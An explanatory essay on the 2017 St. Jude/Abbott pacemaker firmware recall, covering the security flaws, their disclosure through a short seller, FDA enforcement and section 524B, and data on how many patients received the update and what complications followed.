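# The 2017 St. Jude pacemaker firmware recall as a precedent for mandatory software updates

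## What was wrong with the pacemakers, and how did the flaws become public?

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update to the firmware (built-in software) of about 465,000 implanted pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company that Abbott Laboratories had bought that January. The FDA classed the update as a recall, a term that in US device law covers correcting a product as well as removing it, and the pacemakers stayed in their patients. The case bears on whether the law should require updates to products already in use, and whether that duty would fall on the maker, who can supply a fix, or on the doctors and patients, who decide whether to install it.

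The flaws had become public a year earlier, after the security firm that found them told an investor who was betting against St. Jude's shares about them. St. Jude learned of the flaws when the public did.

### How a command reaches the implant

A pacemaker is a small battery-powered computer under the skin of the chest. Wires called leads carry electrical pulses from it to the heart muscle to keep the heart from beating too slowly. An implantable defibrillator (ICD) can do the same and also shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. The August 2017 recall did not cover ICDs, but much of the evidence about St. Jude's security comes from tests on them, because the two kinds of implant shared a radio protocol.

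*A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, by Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who examined the St. Jude system in 2016, describes two ways such implants communicate. One is inductive coupling, which works over a few centimetres, so someone has to hold a wand to the patient's chest. The other is ordinary radio, which works from further away. In the clinic, staff use a machine called a programmer (St. Jude's is the Merlin) to read the implant, change its settings and, with an implantable defibrillator (ICD), order a shock. Only the programmer was meant to send commands. At home, a bedside transmitter called the Merlin@home reads the implant by radio, usually while the patient sleeps, and sends the data to a company server, Merlin.net, where the doctor can view it.

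Securing such a system is hard because an emergency doctor who has never met the patient may need to control the implant at once. As Green puts it, "too much security could hurt you." Many makers therefore design the implant to accept commands over the longer-range radio only after the programmer has made contact through the wand at close range. Green found that St. Jude's implants did not require this step and lacked a strong cryptographic check that a command came from a real programmer. Someone who altered a bedside transmitter could therefore use it to send the programmer's commands, and the implant would carry them out.

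### The three flaws in the government advisory

ICS-CERT, the Homeland Security team then responsible for industrial and medical systems, published the official description of the flaws on the day the FDA announced the pacemaker update. It is now on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). It credits the security firm MedSec Holdings with finding all three flaws and covers pacemakers from the families named in the title made before 28 August 2017.

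The most serious flaw was in authentication, the check that a command comes from an authorised device. An attacker could defeat or bypass this check, which used a key and a time stamp, and then send commands to the pacemaker. This flaw scored 7.5 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10. The second flaw, which scored 5.3, let an attacker run down the battery by repeatedly sending correctly formed radio "wake-up" commands, because the pacemakers did not limit how many they would accept. The last flaw scored 3.1 and affected only the older Accent and Anthem models, which sent patient information to programmers and home monitors without encryption. They also stored some of it unencrypted, whereas the Assurity and Allure models encrypted what they stored.

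All three attacks required the attacker to be within radio range of the patient, and ICS-CERT judged that they required high skill. Researchers had demonstrated the attacks publicly, but no attack code was in circulation. The scores differ because the authentication flaw put the device's data, settings and operation at risk, while the battery flaw affected only its operation and the encryption flaw only some data. A base score measures a flaw's general severity, without accounting for the likelihood of an attack or the patient's condition. The battery flaw therefore scores 5.3 both for a patient who needs pacing occasionally and for a pacing-dependent patient, whose heart would beat too slowly or stop without the device.

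### MedSec, Muddy Waters and the report of 25 August 2016

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes once a fix is ready, or after a fair wait. MedSec, which specialises in health care, had compared the pacemakers and ICDs of the major manufacturers and judged St. Jude's security to be by far the worst. It instead took the results to Muddy Waters Capital, Carson Block's investment firm, which focuses on short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. In a Reuters report by Ransdell Pierson that August, Block said that MedSec had approached him about three months before publication and that he had agreed to pay a licensing fee for the research and a percentage of any profit on the investment.

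Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016 and disclosed its short position and MedSec's share. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reproduces much of the text. The firm described two attacks, a "crash" attack that made implants malfunction and another that drained their batteries, and put their range at roughly 50 feet. It noted that anyone could buy a used transmitter online for $35 or less, and thought that even low-level hackers could exploit the key weaknesses. It called for a recall and forecast that St. Jude might lose close to half its revenue for about two years. It left out the technical details an attacker would need and promised to give a version of the report to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security.

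St. Jude's shares fell more than 8 percent within 90 minutes and closed at $77.82, down 5 percent on the day, according to the Star Tribune's *St. Jude stock tumbles as report questions company's cybersecurity* (2016). The company's chief technology officer, Phil Ebeling, called the allegations "absolutely untrue." St. Jude was selling itself to Abbott for $25 billion at the time. Muddy Waters thought the disclosure could stop the deal, but Abbott completed it in January 2017.

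### What the rival tests found

Five days after the report, a team from the University of Michigan and the start-up Virta Labs published the first outside test. *Correlation is Not Causation* (Fu, 2016) examined one piece of Muddy Waters' evidence, a photograph of a programmer screen full of error messages that supposedly showed an ICD after a crash attack. The team took the same model of ICD, left it unconnected to heart tissue, and fed in harmless electrical noise. The same alerts appeared, while an oscilloscope showed the implant pacing normally at the 40 beats a minute the team had set. Kevin Fu, who led the work, compared the claim to blaming hackers for a keyboard that someone forgot to plug in. He said in a statement that the team was not calling the report false, only "inconclusive", because the evidence did not support its conclusions, as Pressman reported in *Hacking Report on St.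 Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016). Muddy Waters replied that it had expected this because it had withheld the details on purpose.

On 7 September 2016, St. Jude Medical announced a federal lawsuit against Muddy Waters, MedSec and three of their principals. It accused them of false statements, false advertising, conspiracy and market manipulation, and cited the Michigan findings in support. Courthouse News reported that the company sought the short-sale profits and punitive damages.

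The most thorough public test of the claims came from the lawsuit. The defendants hired the security firm Bishop Fox, which sent two of its own people and four outside specialists, including Green, to MedSec's offices in Miami. *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (Livitt, 2016) presented the findings to the court in October. Livitt, a partner at the firm, judged the defendants' security claims "by and large, accurate." His team confirmed that a modified Merlin@home could drain the battery and send programmer commands to both pacemakers and ICDs. It could also switch off all therapy on an ICD and make it deliver the kind of shock that doctors use to induce a lethal rhythm during testing. St. Jude had stated in its complaint that the transmitters could not change therapy settings, which Livitt called "demonstrably false." The company had also argued that most of the findings applied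 to older transmitters without its security upgrades, but MedSec said that the transmitter in one of its shock demonstrations had received new software two days earlier.

Livitt gave weaker support to the claim about the crash attack, which Fu had questioned. After the attack, a pacemaker stopped responding by radio for about ten days but still responded to the wand. Its pacing voltage dropped during the test, and Livitt could not explain why. He declined to give an opinion on whether such an attack could permanently disable an implant. The team measured a range of 10 feet. Drew Porter, the radio specialist who supplied that part of the report's opinion, calculated that the range could be about 45 feet with better antennas and about 100 feet with purpose-built radio equipment. Livitt thought an attack on thousands of patients at once through St. Jude's own servers was plausible, based on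 his experience of breaking into other companies, but he had not examined St. Jude's network. Green calls that scenario "strictly hypothetical."

The defendants paid for Bishop Fox's work, and MedSec supplied the devices and instructions. Bishop Fox deliberately did no research of its own, so its report shows that MedSec's attacks worked as described, but not how hard they would be without MedSec's help. Green, who was paid for a few days' time and travel, adds that the team repeated one attack on a second transmitter in under three hours with inexpensive tools, but the team already had MedSec's software. ICS-CERT's later rating of "high skill" is probably a better guide to the difficulty, and it is hard to reconcile with Muddy Waters' references to low-level hackers.

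On 9 January 2017, the FDA settled the main factual question by confirming that an unauthorised person could alter a Merlin@home and use it to change commands to an implant. Such changes could drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). The agency knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. None of this contradicts the Michigan test, in which Fu showed that one photograph proved nothing, but St. Jude drew far more from that result than it supported.

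Abbott inherited the lawsuit and continued it after the August 2017 recall. That May, before the recall, Muddy Waters had posted a clause from Abbott's confidential settlement proposal on Twitter. The clause would have allowed Muddy Waters to tell the FDA or Homeland Security about flaws in Abbott's devices only under subpoena, and only after notifying Abbott and waiting 14 days. Abbott confirmed to the Star Tribune that the clause was genuine (*Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs*, 2017). The company also said that Muddy Waters had cut the next sentence, which disclaimed any wish to interfere with government inquiries, and that Abbott was only asking for normal disclosure practice. The companies "quietly settled" in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*. Neither side appears to have published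 the terms, so the public doesn't know whether either side paid the other or whether the settlement included a version of that clause.

### Was it right to disclose for profit?

MedSec argued in its defence that a private warning would have achieved nothing. Its chief executive, Justine Bone, said that St. Jude had a record of "sweeping issues such as these under the carpet" and had not fixed flaws that earlier researchers reported, according to The Security Ledger's *The Big Short*. She argued that Block knew how to hold large companies to account. Muddy Waters added that patients had a right to know.

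The FDA's later findings support this argument. In an April 2017 warning letter, it found that St. Jude had failed to incorporate the results of a security assessment it had commissioned in 2014 into its risk estimates. That assessment had already identified a universal unlock code in the company's high-voltage devices as a hazard, according to DOTmed's *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues*. Since St. Jude did not act on that warning, it might well have ignored a private one from outsiders. In the same letter, the FDA also treated the transmitter patch as the corrective action that resulted from St. Jude's evaluation of the short seller's 25 August report. It is impossible to know whether a private approach, with the FDA copied in, would have produced the patch as quickly, because MedSec did not try it.

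Critics objected first that a short seller profits when the share price falls, whether or not anyone repairs the device, and so has reason to describe the danger in the strongest terms. Ken Hoyme, a device-security researcher, found nothing in the report infeasible, but he told the Star Tribune that its authors had presented their findings in the way that would earn them the most money. Joshua Corman, founder of I Am The Cavalry, a group that promotes cooperation between security researchers and industry, feared that even the censored report contained enough detail for others to reproduce the attacks. "If safety was the goal then I think (MedSec's) execution was poor," he told The Security Ledger.

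Patients had been warned, but the transmitter patch was more than four months away and the pacemaker update a full year away. Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist who sat on MedSec's board, was advising his patients to unplug their transmitters. Thomas Crawford, the cardiologist on the Michigan team, gave the opposite advice in *Correlation is Not Causation*, because home monitoring catches failing batteries and changes in heart rhythm early. The FDA also told patients to keep using their devices. A transmitter that stayed unplugged could not receive the repair when it came, a drawback few could have foreseen in August.

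### The transmitter patch of January 2017

St. Jude piloted the fix on 7 December 2016 and released it in full on 9 January 2017, the day of the FDA's confirmation. Homeland Security also held back its formal notice of the flaw until the fix was available, whereas MedSec had gone public before there was one.

The patch addressed a flaw in the transmitter, separate from the three in the pacemakers. The transmitter and Merlin.net did not verify each other's identity, so an attacker could get between them and read or influence their communications, according to CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017). This flaw scored 8.9, higher than any of the pacemaker flaws, largely because an attacker could exploit it over a network from anywhere. Here too, the advisory rated the skill needed as high, and no public attack code was known.

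Version 8.2.2 of the transmitter software fixed the flaw and installed automatically. Over several months, St. Jude sent it to every transmitter with a working Ethernet, WiFi, mobile or landline connection. Patients only had to leave the transmitter plugged in and connected. Doctors did not have to weigh the risks for each patient, and if an installation had failed, it would have disabled the bedside transmitter while the pacemaker kept working.

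The fix left the implants as they were. Bone immediately said that it did not address all the problems, and Green told Abdollah and Perrone (2017), in *US warns of unusual cybersecurity flaw in heart devices*, that many of the more severe flaws in the devices themselves remained. The government's ICS-CERT also noted that St. Jude was still dealing with further security issues. For the pacemakers, that work led to the August 2017 firmware, which limited the commands an implant would accept by radio and added protection against repeated wake-up calls. The firmware could not be sent over a network, so each patient had to come to a clinic, where staff would use the programmer to install it on a device that was keeping the patient's heart beating.

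## Was the 2017 update mandatory, and would it be under today's law?

The 2017 update was optional for both patients and doctors. Abbott began the recall itself, without an order from the FDA to issue the update. A law that Congress passed in 2022 would now require the maker of a new pacemaker to supply such a fix, but it still leaves installation to doctors and patients.

The FDA's own database supports this. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Accent family of pacemakers* (2018) shows that the firm initiated the recall on 28 August 2017 and that it ended on 8 July 2020. The recall was Class II, the middle of the FDA's three grades of risk. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0037-2018* (2017), a copy of the enforcement record for an Assurity model, adds the label "Voluntary: Firm initiated." The database's unit counts are easy to misread because each group of products has its own entry. The Accent entry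 covers only 101 devices, and the 495,011 units in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MerlinHome* (2018) are bedside transmitters. The figure of 465,000 refers to pacemakers implanted in the United States.

Almost all device recalls are voluntary, but firms have less choice than the word suggests. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the agency uses the term "recall" only for products that it considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against, for instance by seizing them. A firm that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must also report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. The FDA ends a recall once the firm has made all reasonable efforts under its agreed plan, even if many devices still run the old software.

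### What the update involved

The FDA approved the firmware on 23 August 2017. Abbott wrote to doctors on 28 August and released the update the next day. Pacemakers made from 28 August came with the new firmware.

Abbott's letter to doctors, *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), described the clinic procedure for updating implanted pacemakers. A company representative first updated the clinic's programmer, which then showed an alert whenever it read an eligible pacemaker. Staff printed or saved the patient's settings, and the doctor selected the update and held the wand over the implant for about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, pacing at 67 beats a minute. It then returned to its earlier settings, which staff had to confirm. After the update, any machine that tried to communicate with the implant had to show it was authorised.

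CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's advice that doctors discuss the risks and benefits of the update with patients at their next regular visit. Doctors were to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient wanted. For pacing-dependent patients, they were to consider doing the update at a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker at hand. Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended replacing the devices as a precaution.

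Abbott told doctors that its recommendations were no substitute for their professional judgment, and some decided against the update. Bruce Lerman, chief of cardiology at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, said the benefit did not necessarily outweigh the risk, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. John Mandrola, a heart-rhythm specialist in Louisville, said he would discuss the update only with patients who asked, although the FDA had advised doctors to raise it. Suzanne Schwartz, the FDA official responsible for the subject, told the same reporter that the agency was in no position to require patients to get the update. She also warned doctors against assuming that the risk of hacking was too low to bother with.

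### Weighing the update against an attack

Abbott's letter gave failure rates from its earlier firmware updates. The last column below applies them to all 465,000 pacemakers.

| Outcome | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | about 107 |
| All device function lost | 0.003% | about 14 |

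Most of these failures are mild. If a pacemaker reloads its old firmware, the patient is no worse off than before, and staff can re-enter lost settings from the printout. The serious failures are the 14 or so pacemakers that would stop working altogether. That estimate is rough because the letter does not give the number of earlier updates behind the rates. The 0.003% rate could come from a single failure in about 33,000 updates.

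A patient who accepts the update takes a 0.003% chance of total failure in order to reduce the chance of an attack. Let *p* be the chance of a serious attack over the remaining life of the pacemaker, and *r* the share of that risk that the update removes. Let *F* be the harm from a total failure during the update, and *A* the harm from the attack. The update is worth having, on this measure alone, when

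*p* × *r* × *A* > 0.00003 × *F*.

If the update removes the whole risk (*r* = 1) and the two harms are equal (*A* = *F*), the break-even value of *p* is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. Across 465,000 patients, that is 14 attacks, each as harmful as a pacemaker that stops working. If the update removes only half the risk, the break-even value doubles to about 1 in 17,000.

The age of the device matters because the patient faces the risk of the update once but the risk of an attack every year. With eight years of battery left, an attack risk of about 1 in 267,000 a year is enough to justify the update. With one year left, the attack risk would have to be about 1 in 33,000 a year, and the patient will soon get a new pacemaker anyway.

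For patients who need pacing only occasionally, a failed pacemaker probably means an operation to replace it, whereas an attacker who made it pace wrongly could do more harm. If the failure is a tenth as bad as the attack, the break-even chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 333,000, and the update looks better. A pacing-dependent patient could die if the pacemaker failed in an ordinary office. An attack that stopped the pacing would be just as dangerous, so the threshold for that attack stays near 1 in 33,000. The failure is worse than a slower attack, such as draining a battery, which home monitoring might catch in time. If it is ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 1 in 3,300. Temporary pacing equipment makes a failure less dangerous, because staff can keep the heart beating while they replace the device. These ratios are only illustrative, but they show why the FDA and Abbott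 gave pacing-dependent patients separate advice about where to have the update.

No one knew *p*. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital, which did not recommend the update, put the chance of a hack at "one-in-a-billion." At that rate, the update would be 30,000 times as likely as an attacker to disable a pacemaker. But his number was a figure of speech, and the absence of known attacks is little evidence of what would happen if someone published a working tool. The FDA had conceded in its 2016 guidance that the probability of an exploit is often very difficult to estimate. The guidance prefers a scoring system, but it accepts the conventional fallback of assuming a reasonable worst case, or even treating the attack as certain. A doctor would always update if he treated the attack as certain, and never if he used Zweibel's number. The arithmetic cannot settle which probability to use, which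 is a good reason to be wary of a rule that fixes one answer for every patient.

### What pressed Abbott to supply a fix

Schwartz called the risk from the flaws "unacceptable" and said the FDA felt strongly that Abbott should make a fix available. The agency had several ways to press the company to do so.

FDA had sent Abbott a warning letter on 12 April 2017, after a ten-day inspection of the St. Jude plant in Sylmar, California. *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017) concerns the defibrillators and the Merlin@home monitor and does not mention the pacemakers. Many of its findings are about batteries. St. Jude had repeatedly recorded that the cause of early battery failure "could not be determined", even where its supplier had evidence of short circuits from lithium deposits. In 2014 it told its managers and medical advisers that no death was directly related to the problem,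 although one such death had already occurred. After recalling the defibrillators in October 2016, it shipped ten of them to its sales representatives, and doctors implanted another seven that representatives already held.

The security findings went beyond the ignored 2014 assessment. St. Jude had tested that the transmitter's network ports opened for authorised connections, but not that they stayed closed to unauthorised ones. The FDA also faulted how St. Jude produced its January 2017 transmitter patch. The company had released the patch before opening a formal corrective action process, and had not confirmed that the root cause was fully investigated or checked that the patch worked without adversely affecting the device. The agency therefore wanted fixes to be properly tested as well as prompt, and testing probably mattered more for an implant than for a bedside transmitter.

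In the letter, the FDA gave Abbott 15 business days to reply and threatened seizure, injunction and fines. It also said it would not approve applications for related Class III devices until Abbott had corrected the violations. (Class III is the highest-risk class for devices, but not for recalls.) That was a serious threat to a company that had just bought a maker of such devices. Abbott also needed the FDA's approval to release the pacemaker firmware.

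It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Abbott described the firmware as part of a series of planned updates that had begun in January, three months before the letter. The FDA closed the matter in April 2020, when it wrote in *Abbott MARCS-CMS 519686* (2020) that Abbott appeared to have addressed the violations.

In December 2016, FDA had also published its expectations for makers in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). The guidance asks a maker to judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be harmed, on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic," and then decide whether the risk is "controlled" (acceptable) or "uncontrolled." Fixes for controlled risks count as routine updates, which makers generally don't need to report. An uncontrolled risk calls for remediation, but a warning that tells users how to reduce the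 risk to an acceptable level can be enough, without a patch. Innolitics' transcript of the document, *2016 FDA Guidance* (2016), shows that it also covers devices already in use.

According to FDAnews' *Final Guidance Addresses Medical Device Cybersecurity Reports* (2017), a maker need not report an uncontrolled risk if the flaw has caused no known deaths or serious injuries and the maker meets deadlines at 30 and 60 days. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it must tell its users, identify interim protections and plan a fix. The pacemaker firmware came a year after Muddy Waters' report, so Abbott could not have used this exemption.

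None of this bound Abbott directly. The guidance is explicitly nonbinding, and the word "should" in it means a recommendation. Its force came from the binding quality regulation behind it, which requires manufacturers to analyse risks and correct faults. The FDA enforced that regulation in the warning letter.

### Could the FDA have ordered the recall?

The FDA can order a device recall under section 518(e) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Notification and other remedies*). The agency must first find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. It then orders the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. After offering the maker a hearing, the FDA can expand the order to require a recall.

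A Class II risk falls short of that threshold almost by definition, because the FDA's test for a Class I recall uses nearly the same words as section 518(e). Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where the probability of serious harm is "remote." Congress also wrote that the agency "shall" issue an order once it makes the finding, so the FDA would have had to act if it had thought the pacemakers met the test. A real attack, or attack code in circulation, might have led the FDA to move the recall into Class I.

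This can be consistent with Schwartz's description of the risk as "unacceptable," because even a remote chance of killing someone can be too high when the maker can reduce it.

A recall order would have been a poor tool even for a Class I recall. Doctors cannot just stop using a pacemaker that is keeping a patient alive, and the law accounts for this by requiring that a recall order "not include recall of a device from individuals." The FDA's regulation repeats this limit (LegalFix). The limit arguably covers only taking devices away, which a firmware correction does not do. On that reading, the FDA could order a manufacturer to offer an update for implanted devices. The order would still not bind patients, because such orders go to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers.

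Section 518(b) was a more plausible route to a compulsory fix. It allows the FDA to order a maker to submit a plan to repair or replace a device, or refund its price, at no charge to the patient. The agency must find an "unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health" that a warning alone would not remove. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the maker fell short of the state of the art when it designed or built the device, and that poor maintenance or use by others did not cause the risk. MedSec's comparison with rival makers would have helped the FDA make its case about the design. Proving an unreasonable risk of substantial harm would have been harder because there were no known attacks. Abbott produced the firmware without such an order, and an order would have required Abbott to supply the repair but would not have required patients to accept it.

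### What section 524B changed

Congress turned part of the 2016 guidance into law on 29 December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Act, effective 29 March 2023. In the U.S. Code, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a "cyber device" as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. A new pacemaker built like St. Jude's would very probably count, since it runs firmware and reaches the internet through its bedside transmitter. The section's duties also extend to "related systems", which should include the transmitter.

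A company that applies to market such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing flaws after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also "make available" updates and patches on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and "as soon as possible" outside that cycle for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. Congress set no number of days for either, so the company and the FDA could still disagree about whether a year was too long.

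A maker takes on the duty when it applies to market a device. A pacemaker that the FDA approved before the section took effect is therefore not covered, unless the maker files a new application of a kind the section lists. This excludes the pacemakers recalled in 2017, and the gap is large because pacemakers stay implanted for years. Congress added a note preserving the FDA's other powers over the security of older devices, so the agency can still press their makers as it pressed Abbott. The FDA can also exempt types of device from the section.

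The FDA has since explained how it expects makers to comply. According to its *Cybersecurity* page, it added a part on section 524B to its guidance for new applications in June 2025. It replaced that version on 3 February 2026 (Innolitics transcript, 2026), one day after a revised quality regulation based on an international standard took effect. These documents are nonbinding too. For the duty to supply patches, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* also refers makers to the 2016 guidance, which remains the agency's main guidance on handling flaws in devices already sold.

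If the same three flaws were found in a pacemaker covered by section 524B, the authentication flaw would almost certainly need a patch as soon as possible, given that Schwartz considered the risk unacceptable. The battery flaw probably would too, because the FDA said rapid battery depletion could harm patients. The missing encryption might wait for the regular update cycle, since the 2016 guidance does not count a loss of private data as harm to the patient. The maker would have to supply the patches even if no short seller had publicized the flaws. But section 524B places no duty on hospitals, doctors or patients and sets no target for how many devices must receive a patch, so Lerman and Zweibel could give their patients the same advice today.

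## How many patients got the update, and what harm came of updating or not updating?

The transmitter patch reached more than 80 percent of actively monitored patients within two months. Two years after the pacemaker update came out, only about a quarter of Abbott's active implants, defibrillators included, had new firmware. Doctors replaced nine pacemakers because of failed updates, about 1 in 24,500. No one has reported an attack that harmed a patient, but one woman whose defibrillator still ran the old firmware received painful shocks that she probably did not need.

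### Uptake

In *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*, Leslie Saxon gave an early figure of about 300,000 transmitters reached by the patch, which installed itself. Saxon is a professor of medicine at the University of Southern California and chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity. A 2022 case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues, *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, put the eventual share at nearly 100 percent of transmitters in active use. Neither figure includes patients who had unplugged their transmitters.

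Saxon said that about 25 percent of patients who had been to a clinic since the recall notice had received the pacemaker firmware update. The share of all patients must have been lower, because those who had not yet been to a clinic had no chance to get it.

Later counts include a second update. On 11 April 2018 the FDA approved security firmware for 11 families of St. Jude defibrillators, according to *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (Mulero, 2018). The update also made the implant vibrate if its battery was draining fast, to warn of the lithium fault behind the 2016 recall. In 2017 the FDA had advised doctors to discuss the update with patients. In 2018 it was firmer and, as the American Hospital Association told its members, recommended that all eligible patients receive the new update at their next regular visit or when appropriate, although the preferences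 of patient and doctor still counted.

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported that about 406,000 pacemakers and ICDs had been updated worldwide. The fullest study, *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (Saxon, Varma and colleagues, 2020), counted updates and device replacements worldwide. Qian and colleagues also give its results.

| Update | Share reached | Share of what | Source |
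|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter patch, after two months | over 80% | actively monitored patients | Saxon |
| Pacemaker firmware, 2018 | about 25% | patients with a clinic visit since the notice | Saxon |
| Pacemaker and ICD firmware, September 2019 | about 25% | all active Abbott pacemakers and ICDs | Abbott |
| Pacemaker and ICD firmware, 2020 | 24% | active pacemakers and ICDs | Qian and colleagues |

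None of these figures is the share of the 465,000 American pacemakers in the 2017 recall that got the update. The 220,500 updated pacemakers in the 2020 study were spread across the world, so dividing that number by 465,000, which gives 47 percent, does not give the American share. Abbott's figures imply about 1.6 million active devices in all. Qian and colleagues describe Abbott's 25 percent as a share of patients followed through Merlin@home, a smaller group than the "all active" devices in Abbott's letter.

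Still, the gap between the two routes is too wide for the different denominators to explain. The transmitter patch reached about 150,000 units a month, and the firmware about 17,000 implants a month over two years. The need for a clinic visit explains some of the delay, but it cannot explain most of the shortfall by September 2019, because people with these implants normally have them checked at least once a year. Most of the patients without the update had probably had their implant checked with a programmer that could have installed it.

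### What happened to the patients who were updated

Before the release, Abbott had expected 0.161 percent of updates to fail partway. The observed rate for the pacemakers was 0.62 percent, nearly four times as high, according to Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018). All the devices whose updates failed recovered. Another 0.14 percent of patients felt discomfort.

In its November 2019 letter, Abbott reported much lower figures, with complications of any type at 0.032 percent, or about 130 patients. The last column below applies the letter's rates to the 406,000 updates.

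| Complication | Rate | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from backup pacing | 0.020% | 81 |
| Minor harm, such as dizziness or breathlessness | 0.007% | 28 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 0.0002% | 1 |
| Further surgery | 0.004% | 16 |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Abbott reported complications of any kind in 0.050 percent of pacemaker patients, but discomfort alone had affected 0.14 percent in the first months. Perhaps clinics stopped reporting minor complaints once the update became routine, or Abbott changed what it counted. The surgery figure is more credible because it agrees with the 2020 study and a clinic is unlikely to replace an implant without telling the manufacturer.

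That study found that doctors had replaced 9 of the 220,500 updated pacemakers and 8 of the 196,800 updated ICDs. These devices were permanently stuck in backup mode, and staff could no longer program their pacing or defibrillation. Abbott attributed the ICD replacements to an existing hardware fault and the pacemaker replacements to "physician discretion or situation specific issues", so some of the nine pacemakers may not have needed replacing.

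Nine in 220,500 is 0.0041 percent, close to Abbott's forecast of 0.003 percent for total loss of function, which would have meant six or seven pacemakers. With so few cases, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 1 in 54,000 and 1 in 13,000. The failures were less severe than forecast, because a pacemaker stuck in backup mode still paces the heart. The patient needs an operation but is unlikely to die waiting for it. If that operation is a tenth as bad as a serious cyberattack, the update was worth having for anyone whose chance of such an attack was above roughly 1 in 245,000, assuming the update removed that risk entirely.

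Pacing-dependent patients need a separate calculation, but the data are least informative about them. They were less likely to get the update, so the average rates mostly describe people who could tolerate a pause in pacing. Abbott linked the dizziness, breathlessness and fainting in its table to a brief loss of pacing, which these patients had most reason to fear. Their rate could be higher than the 0.007 percent among everyone updated.

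Early reports had been more favourable. Saxon wrote in 2018 that the update had left no pacemaker permanently inoperable. Woods, Coravos and Corman (2019), in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, cited a study led by Saxon, *Factors Influencing the Decision to Proceed to Firmware Upgrades to Implanted Pacemakers* (2018), as finding that 25 percent of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Corman, who had criticised MedSec's disclosure in 2016, used the case to argue for routine updates.

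A series of updates with no failures is weak evidence about a risk this small. If *n* updates produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand updates without a failure would rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,300. At the rate that later emerged, 1 in 24,500, a series of that size would have contained no replaced pacemaker two times out of three. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 73,500 updates without a failure.

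No single hospital can collect that many. Baranchuk, Alexander and colleagues (2018) described local experience with the pacemaker upgrade in *Pacemaker Cybersecurity*. Qian and colleagues cite that paper, along with Abbott's figures and a later ICD study, to support the view that the risk is low. The complications they list are palpitations, stimulation around the implant, discomfort, and updates that leave the device in backup mode. Local series like this show what kinds of trouble to expect and can catch faults that a maker's categories miss. For example, *Pacemaker firmware update and interrogation malfunction* (Lee, Henrich and colleagues, 2019) reported a fault in reading a pacemaker after its update. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices*, a review of deaths in people with heart implants, considers updates necessary but advises particular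 care when staff read a device after an update, above all in pacing-dependent patients.

During the ICD update, the implant could not deliver a shock for about three minutes, so the programmer would not start the update if the patient's heart was racing. In four ICD families, a fault in the radio hardware could also leave the device stuck in backup mode, which happened in 0.0037 percent of cases. Abbott's remedy was new programmer software that would detect the fault before the update, which it expected to halve the overall rate of further surgery to 0.002 percent. That software was still awaiting approval in November 2019, about 19 months after the ICD update came out, but Abbott continued to recommend the update for all eligible patients.

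### Why doctors and patients declined

The main reason doctors gave for not installing the update was fear of the update itself. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, warned that the pacemaker might not pace for one to three minutes during the download and that a very few devices might fail permanently. It also reported that others had been unable to duplicate the vulnerability, but Bishop Fox and the FDA had both confirmed it. A doctor at the University of Kansas Health System said that its staff did not encourage patients to have the patch, because of concern about what it might do to the device.

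In the 2020 study, pacing dependence was independently associated with not getting the update. Saxon and her co-authors defended those decisions and went further, writing that "deferring an update is a justifiable decision" because no one had reported a breach of the affected devices. This position is striking because Abbott and the FDA were recommending the update for all eligible patients, and the study's lead author had chaired Abbott's advisory board. It is also hard to treat the 24 percent update rate simply as a failure of compliance, since some patients went without the update because their doctors had weighed the matter and made a defensible choice.

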